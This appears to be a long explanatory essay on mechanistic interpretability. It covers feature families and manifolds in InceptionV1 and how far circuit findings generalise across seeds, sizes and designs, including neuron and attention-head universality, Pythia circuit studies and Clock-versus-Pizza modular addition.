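The Circuits team sorted early vision neurons into families by hand, and warned that some of the families might just be convenient labels. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tried to automate this sorting for layer 3b.

The method starts with 32 versions of each photograph, made by rotating it to 16 angles, 22.5 degrees apart, and mirroring each result. The program uses the activations at one point in the original photograph to predict the activations at the matching point in all 32 versions. Each dictionary entry therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version, and rotating a feature by 90 degrees shifts its blocks by four places. The program compares two features by trying all 32 rearrangements of one feature's blocks and keeping the best match. Two curve detectors at different orientations then count as nearly identical,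 while a curve detector and a fur detector still count as different.

When Gorton plotted the features by this measure, they formed clusters that largely matched the hand-made families. An ordinary autoencoder's features for the same layer were much harder to separate. The blocks also showed each feature's symmetries without anyone drawing test images. A curve detector matched itself only after a full turn, while a line detector also matched itself after half a turn.

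This is some evidence that the families reflect real structure in the network. However, the program groups features that are rotations of one another because Gorton designed it to, and the Circuits team had also used rotation to recognise many of its families. The evidence would be stronger if a method that wasn't designed around rotation produced the same groups. A person also still has to look at each cluster and name it. Bozoukov suggested having other AI models describe InceptionV1's features, which would help with this step.

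### Ten detectors or one continuous feature?

If autoencoders find curve detectors between the known ones, a larger dictionary might find more between those. At some point it becomes doubtful whether these are separate features. Olah discussed this problem in July 2024 in one of Anthropic's informal updates. Any feature with several dimensions can also be described as a collection of one-dimensional features, but Olah thought it more natural to describe it as a single multidimensional feature if the representation is continuous. For example, a model might represent midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday.

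Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, looked for signs of this in layer 3b. A manifold here is a continuous curve or surface of possible activations, such as a circle of orientations. They trained an autoencoder with 7,680 entries and found that a meaningful fraction of them pointed in almost the same direction as another entry. The autoencoder may have been covering a manifold with many narrow slices, or it may have learned some features twice, since the penalty is the same for one entry at strength 1 as for two identical entries at strength 0.5.

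Their experiments on artificial data don't settle the question. Autoencoders given points around a circle kept improving slightly as they gained dozens of entries. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature can be weak or strong, the improvement stopped at about two entries per dimension.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argued for the continuous description. Its co-authors include Nick Cammarata, who led the original work on curve detectors. The team replaced the single directions in an autoencoder's dictionary with blocks of several directions. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but an active block can use any combination of its directions. A single block with 16 dimensions responded to curves at every orientation, while neurons and autoencoder features each covered a narrow range. On this view, the ten neurons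 and the missing detectors each covered part of the same feature.

They then examined how the block's output m changes as a drawn curve turns through an angle θ. Since the output returns to its starting point after a full turn, it can be written as

m(θ) = m_0 + Σ_ω (a_ω cos ωθ + b_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here m_0 is a constant and a_ω and b_ω are vectors. The terms for each ω form a harmonic. The first harmonic repeats after 360 degrees, the second after 180 and the third after 120. These three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. To check that the second and third weren't noise, Fel and colleagues replaced everything in the block's input except the first harmonic with equally strong noise. The second and third then accounted for 0.04% each.

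The extra harmonics make it easier to tell similar curves apart. If each harmonic traces a perfect circle, two curves 45 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the first harmonic alone, but about 0.37 with all three. Olah had suspected in 2024 that networks might use extra dimensions this way and warned against dismissing them as noise.

I'm less sure that the harmonics favour one continuous feature over a set of detectors. A neuron that fires only for a narrow range of orientations has a bump-shaped response, and a narrow bump always contains higher harmonics. A ring of identical, evenly spaced curve detectors would therefore produce the same kind of pattern. Fel and colleagues also showed that blocks describe activations more compactly than single directions do, but they measured this on DINOv3, a much newer model. For InceptionV1, the block's main advantage is that it keeps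 all the orientations together. In their blog post about the research, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun say that ordinary autoencoders fragment such shapes more than they lose them, and further analysis can put the pieces back together.

Fel and colleagues also offer an explanation for an old observation, that some families of curve neurons respond the same way after half a turn. They say these neurons read the second harmonic, which has the same symmetry, but they don't trace the weights that would connect the neurons to it. *Curve Circuits* set a higher standard in 2021 by rebuilding the detectors from an account of their weights, and someone could test the new explanation the same way.

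## When does a finding in one model hold in others?

The findings about curves in layer 3b of InceptionV1 all describe a single set of trained weights, and so do those about the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Most readers of this research want to know about neural networks in general, or at least about language models. Olah and colleagues' universality hypothesis would let them generalise, but in 2020 it rested on a couple of features in a few vision networks. Researchers have since trained the same designs many times to see what recurs.

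### What would make two circuits the same?

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes research that describes an individual case, as a biographer does, from research that treats individual cases as samples and looks for general laws. Interpretability researchers mostly want general laws, but they rarely say which population of models the model they studied represents.

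Someone who only wants to describe GPT-2 small can list the heads in a circuit, such as head 1 of layer 9, and stop there. The list is useless for any other model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A general claim has to be about something else, and Trott proposes five ways in which circuits in two models could correspond:

| Axis | What the two models share | What a match would look like for induction heads |
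|---|---|---|
| Function | Heads that do the same job | Both have heads that predict whatever followed the current token last time |
| Position | The depth of those heads | The heads are about halfway through each model |
| Development | When the heads form | They form after a few billion tokens of training |
| Relations | How the heads connect to other parts | They read from a previous-token head in an earlier layer |
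| Configuration | Geometry | Their weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

Trott treats function as the minimum and the other four as further evidence. Even induction heads don't always match on all five. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2's induction heads rely on a different kind of earlier head than the tiny models' induction heads do, so the two sets of heads would match in function but not in relations.

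### How much can one model show?

Suppose that a fraction p of some population of models contains a mechanism. If a researcher draws n models from it independently, the chance that all n contain the mechanism is pⁿ. When all n do contain it, the one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Models examined, all with the mechanism | Lower bound on its prevalence |
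|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 59 | 95% |

One model therefore supports only the claim that at least 5% of the population has the mechanism. Finding it in nine models out of nine raises that bound to 72%, but a single failure among the nine lowers it to 57%. The formula doesn't include the time spent on each model, so thousands of hours with InceptionV1 made the claims about InceptionV1 more reliable without raising the bound for the population.

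The calculation leaves out any other reason to expect the mechanism. Copying repeated text helps every language model predict the next word, so finding an induction head in one model is stronger evidence that others have them than the 5% figure implies. Nobody had a comparable reason to expect a head that lowers the score of the correct name.

The formula also requires a defined population and independent draws. Training one design from nine random seeds meets both conditions, because the population is every network that recipe could produce and each seed gives a random draw from it. But companies and laboratories build published models for commercial or research purposes, borrow one another's designs, and train on overlapping text. As Trott points out, the models that exist are not a representative sample of the models that could exist. *Reading Without a Reader* found strong induction heads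 in all eight of the small open models it covered, which would give a bound of 69% if those eight had been drawn at random. If several of them have the heads because they share a recipe, however, they count as fewer than eight independent draws.

### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tried out the framework on previous-token heads, which are simple and probably useful to any language model. The experiment covered nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Trott ran all 36 models on ten English stories, at 16 points in their training, and scored each head by the average share of attention it gave to the token just before the current one. For a sentence of T tokens, the score is

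R_h = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_i A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to T

The highest-scoring head in each model developed in much the same way. Its score began to rise between steps 512 and 2,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step, not on the model's size or seed, accounted for 95% of the variation in the score. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

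The 95% is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because any group of curves that start low and rise at about the same time will fit a common curve well. Also, 12 of the 16 points come from the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps. Still, the test would have detected a seed whose heads formed only after step 50,000.

The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads tended to be in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, Trott found only some tendency for them to be near the middle of the network. The experiment also measured only where the heads attend, not what they do with the information. It therefore didn't test function, the one axis Trott considers essential.

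These are nine draws from each of four narrow populations, all trained on the Pile, so it would be wrong to treat them as 36 draws from the population of language models, which would give a bound of 92%.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same pattern for a more complex ability, telling apart the meanings of an ambiguous word. For example, "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb" use "lamb" in different senses. They tested how well the distance between the model's vectors for "lamb" in the two phrases predicted people's ratings of how related the senses are. They also looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning.

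One study followed nine seeds of Pythia-14M through all 154 saved copies. Performance changed sharply at similar points in every seed, and attention to the clue changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to the clue most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Someone who found the head in one seed and looked in the same layer of another would often have missed it.

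Layers 3 and 4 are neighbours in a six-layer model, so the difference is modest. The researchers removed heads only from the main release of the model, so their tests don't show whether the layer 4 heads in other seeds have the same function as the layer 3 heads they tested.

Size mattered more than the seed. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in Pythia-14M attended to "of" instead of the clue, "friendly". None of that model's heads attended to the clue under every change they tried. Pythia-410M had several that still attended to it, even when it was a verb or a noun. Describing the heads as telling meanings apart therefore overstates what they do in Pythia-14M.

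### Do neurons and heads recur across seeds?

The best-known study of neurons across seeds is *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024). They used five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium that another group had trained from different seeds. They chose models with the same design and data because if neurons didn't match under these conditions, they were unlikely to match in models that differ more.

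They ran the models on 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation ρ between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the others. With so many neurons, even an unrelated one will have a fairly good match somewhere, so they subtracted a baseline. For neuron i, the excess correlation is the average over the other models of

max_j ρ(i, j) − max_r ρ(i, r)

Here j indexes the other model's neurons and r indexes random mixtures of them. If single neurons were no more meaningful than random mixtures, the difference would be about zero.

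Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they admitted that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The researchers wondered whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow, but couldn't tell from three models.

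The few that passed were mostly easy to interpret. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet had a universal neuron that fired most strongly on the letter itself and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons fired after a comma or in medical texts. In the late layers, some neurons raised the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others lowered them.

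This second group followed a pattern that didn't depend on matching individual neurons. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the scores of related tokens became more common after the halfway point, and neurons that lower them predominated at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. So the number of neurons of each kind, and roughly where they occur, were similar across seeds, sizes and two model families, although almost no individual neuron had a counterpart.

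The low percentages are stronger evidence that neurons are the wrong unit to compare than that networks learn different features. If two networks spread the same feature over different neurons, no pair of neurons will match. For example, Bricken and colleagues matched an Arabic feature across networks trained from two different seeds, but no single neuron in the first network was dedicated to it.

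The minority of neurons that recur across models may be important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked these neurons through training and reports that they appear early and tend to stay universal, especially in later layers. Setting them to zero changed the models' predictions, while setting all the other neurons to zero had very little effect. This is surprising because there are many more of the other neurons, and the experiment would be worth repeating in another family of models.

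Bali, Stanley and colleagues (February 2026) ran the largest test so far for attention heads in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained more than 1,200 GPT-like models in 26 configurations, with 2 to 12 layers and 7 to 124 million parameters. They trained each smaller configuration 50 times and each of the two versions of GPT-2 small five times.

They compared heads by their attention patterns on 100 prompts. A pattern says how much each token attends to each other token, so it means the same thing in every model. For a head h, they found the most similar head g in the same layer of each other run and averaged the results:

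stability(h) = average over other runs of max_g similarity(h, g)

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the end. The dip was larger in deeper models and on longer prompts, and allowing matches from any layer barely changed it.

Attention shares are never negative, so even two unrelated heads have some similarity, and a stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. Heads that resemble many others also tend to score higher, since a good match for them is easy to find. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers differ most from their neighbours, which may explain part of the dip.

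They also found that in later layers, the less stable heads tended to be the ones whose removal hurt the model more. The correlations were small and noisy, but if they hold up, researchers who look for important heads will often pick ones that another training run wouldn't produce. Stability also depended on the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. Switching from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks weights differently, made heads in the deeper models noticeably more stable, while the models' predictions stayed about equally good. Whether a circuit recurs can therefore depend on a setting that people normally choose for other reasons.

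The residual stream was more similar across runs than the heads, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the team measured the stream with a method that ignores rotations and the heads with one that doesn't need to ignore them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) centres on the view that two networks trained from different seeds learn the same features if some rotation lines up one network's activations with the other's. It reports evidence for this view from a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M, and predicts that tools based on activations, such as sparse autoencoders, will transfer between seeds better than tools based on weights.

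Some of this follows from the design of transformers, since one can rotate the residual stream without changing what the model does. But a rotation alone can't explain why weights would carry over badly, because the token-to-token tables that Elhage and colleagues used to read one-layer models stay the same under any rotation. If models trained from two seeds have different tables, they differ in more than coordinates.

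### The same steps with different heads

Comparing seeds is a mild test because the training recipe stays the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia models of different sizes, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. They studied four simple tasks, including the indirect-object and greater-than tasks previously studied in GPT-2 small. For each task, they used a program to estimate how much each connection mattered, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

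The kinds of attention head these tasks need appeared at similar points in training across models of different sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers, which copy the right name to the output, formed between 2 and 8 billion.

Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost that role late in training, just as a head six layers later took it on, and the model's performance stayed the same.

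Tigges and colleagues tested whether the method had changed along with the heads. They identified the indirect-object circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M and divided it into three steps. For each step, they removed the heads responsible and compared the damage with the damage from removing everything that could have fed into the same point. Those heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and for more than 70% in the last step. These figures stayed stable through training once the circuit had formed, and were also high in the larger models.

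The heads in GPT-2 small seem to rely on position vectors that Pythia lacks. Pythia's circuit still passes on the position of the repeated name, so it must get that information in another way. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model used no duplicate-token heads, though the others did. Pythia's counterparts of GPT-2 small's negative name movers lower the score of the wrong name, which helps the model choose the right one.

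The study is good evidence that a description of a circuit's steps lasts longer than a list of its heads. It is weaker evidence that the models share a whole algorithm, because the three measures test whether known steps matter, and a larger model could have additional steps they don't cover. Circuits did tend to have more parts in larger models, with a correlation between model size and number of parts of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. The team studied one training run of each size, from one model family, on tasks that small models can do, and warned that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of solutions.

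### Different ways to add on a clock face

Networks trained on arithmetic can learn very different solutions even to an easy task. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and several colleagues analyzed a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. It placed the numbers around circles and added their angles.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this to other operations that combine two things into a third, such as performing one shuffle of five cards after another. They proposed that networks represent each shuffle a by a matrix ρ(a), multiply the matrices, and give each possible answer c the score

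tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and here it is highest for the right answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle.

A set of shuffles can be turned into matrices in several ways, so Chughtai and colleagues could compare which ones different networks learned. They trained two designs on seven operations with four seeds each, and one design on the five-card problem with 50 seeds. All the networks seemed to use the general method, but they differed in which sets of matrices they used and how many. Across the 50 seeds, two sets were common, others appeared less often, and one never appeared. The researchers called this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share principles, and against strong universality, in which they share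 particular features and circuits.

Even the weak version ran into trouble. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found two methods. The first is Nanda's, which they called the Clock. The second, the Pizza, takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, with 30 degrees per hour:

| Numbers | Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
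|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 30° | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 210° | 0.87 |
| 10 and 4 | 2 | None | 0 |

The directions 30° and 210° lie on one line through the centre. Midpoints for every other pair that adds up to 2 are on the same line, so the network can get the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This fails for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other, because the centre is on every line. The two methods therefore produce different scores for an answer c:

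Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is small when the numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

The two networks in the main comparison differed only in their attention. An ordinary one-layer transformer learned the Clock, while a version that gave every token equal attention learned the Pizza. On each of the second network's three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. The difference in attention plausibly explains the result, because the Clock has to multiply two inputs, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute.

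Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp boundary between the methods, which shifted as networks became wider. They had to set aside most of the networks they trained, because only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest got every answer right by other means, which the team mostly left unexplained.

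*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that another team examined shuffling networks trained under the same conditions as those of Chughtai and colleagues and concluded that the networks use an entirely different method, based on sorting the shuffles into classes. The paper itself argues that all the solutions to modular addition share one abstract algorithm. This may be right, but almost any two methods look alike if described abstractly enough, so a shared description is useful only if it still predicts something about the next network.

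*Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) found much more agreement among networks trained on modular addition with several learning rules and seeds. It used a measure from Zhong and colleagues that is low if the network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong's Pizza network measured 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85, and anything under 0.6 counted as Pizza. Every seed under every rule measured between 0.976 and 0.990.

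In the same paper, the Clock formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores made up to follow the Pizza formula exactly, and the reverse was also true. So a researcher who expected a Clock and tested only for that could easily have reported one in a network that used the Pizza.

These studies suggest that changing the random seed mostly alters the details of a solution, such as which circles or matrices a network uses, while changing the network's design can alter the method. They also show that two networks can perform perfectly on the same data using different algorithms. The studies involve tiny networks and exact tasks, so they can't show how often this happens in language models.

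### What if there is only one copy?

Hardly any models come with extra seeds or saved copies from training, which makes this testing difficult. Trott concedes this but replies that a problem is no less important because it is hard to study. Pythia and OLMo 2 provide some of what is needed. Comparing where heads are located or how they connect requires only finished models, and Bali and colleagues showed that researchers can retrain many small models themselves.

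This reply is fair for small models, but the comparisons across seeds described here stop at 410 million parameters. Some mechanisms, such as function vector heads, matter mainly in larger models, and nobody is likely to train nine copies of a leading commercial model to compare their circuits.

Another objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in each new model, so nobody will need to generalise. Trott answers that researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble one another. The objection is stronger in practice, because if checking a model takes an afternoon, checking is safer than inferring from other models. But the tools have to be reliable first, and the mix-up between Clock and Pizza shows how a check can succeed for the wrong reason.

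If millions of people use a model, a finding about how it works is valuable even if no other model works that way. They all run the same weights, so the researcher doesn't need to sample other models. The researcher can instead apply the formula for prevalence to prompts, which are easy to collect. If a mechanism is at work in 300 out of 300 prompts drawn at random from what people actually ask, it is probably at work in at least 99% of such prompts. Few circuit studies sample prompts this way. Most use a handful of templates, or examples chosen because the method worked on them.

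A finding of this kind lasts only as long as the model does, and companies continue to train models after releasing them. Tigges and colleagues give some reason to think that the steps of a circuit can survive more training, although they didn't study fine-tuning. The particular heads that carry out those steps may change. For example, someone monitoring head 6 of layer 4 in Pythia-160M to see which name the model was about to copy would have needed to switch to a different head after 30 billion tokens of training.
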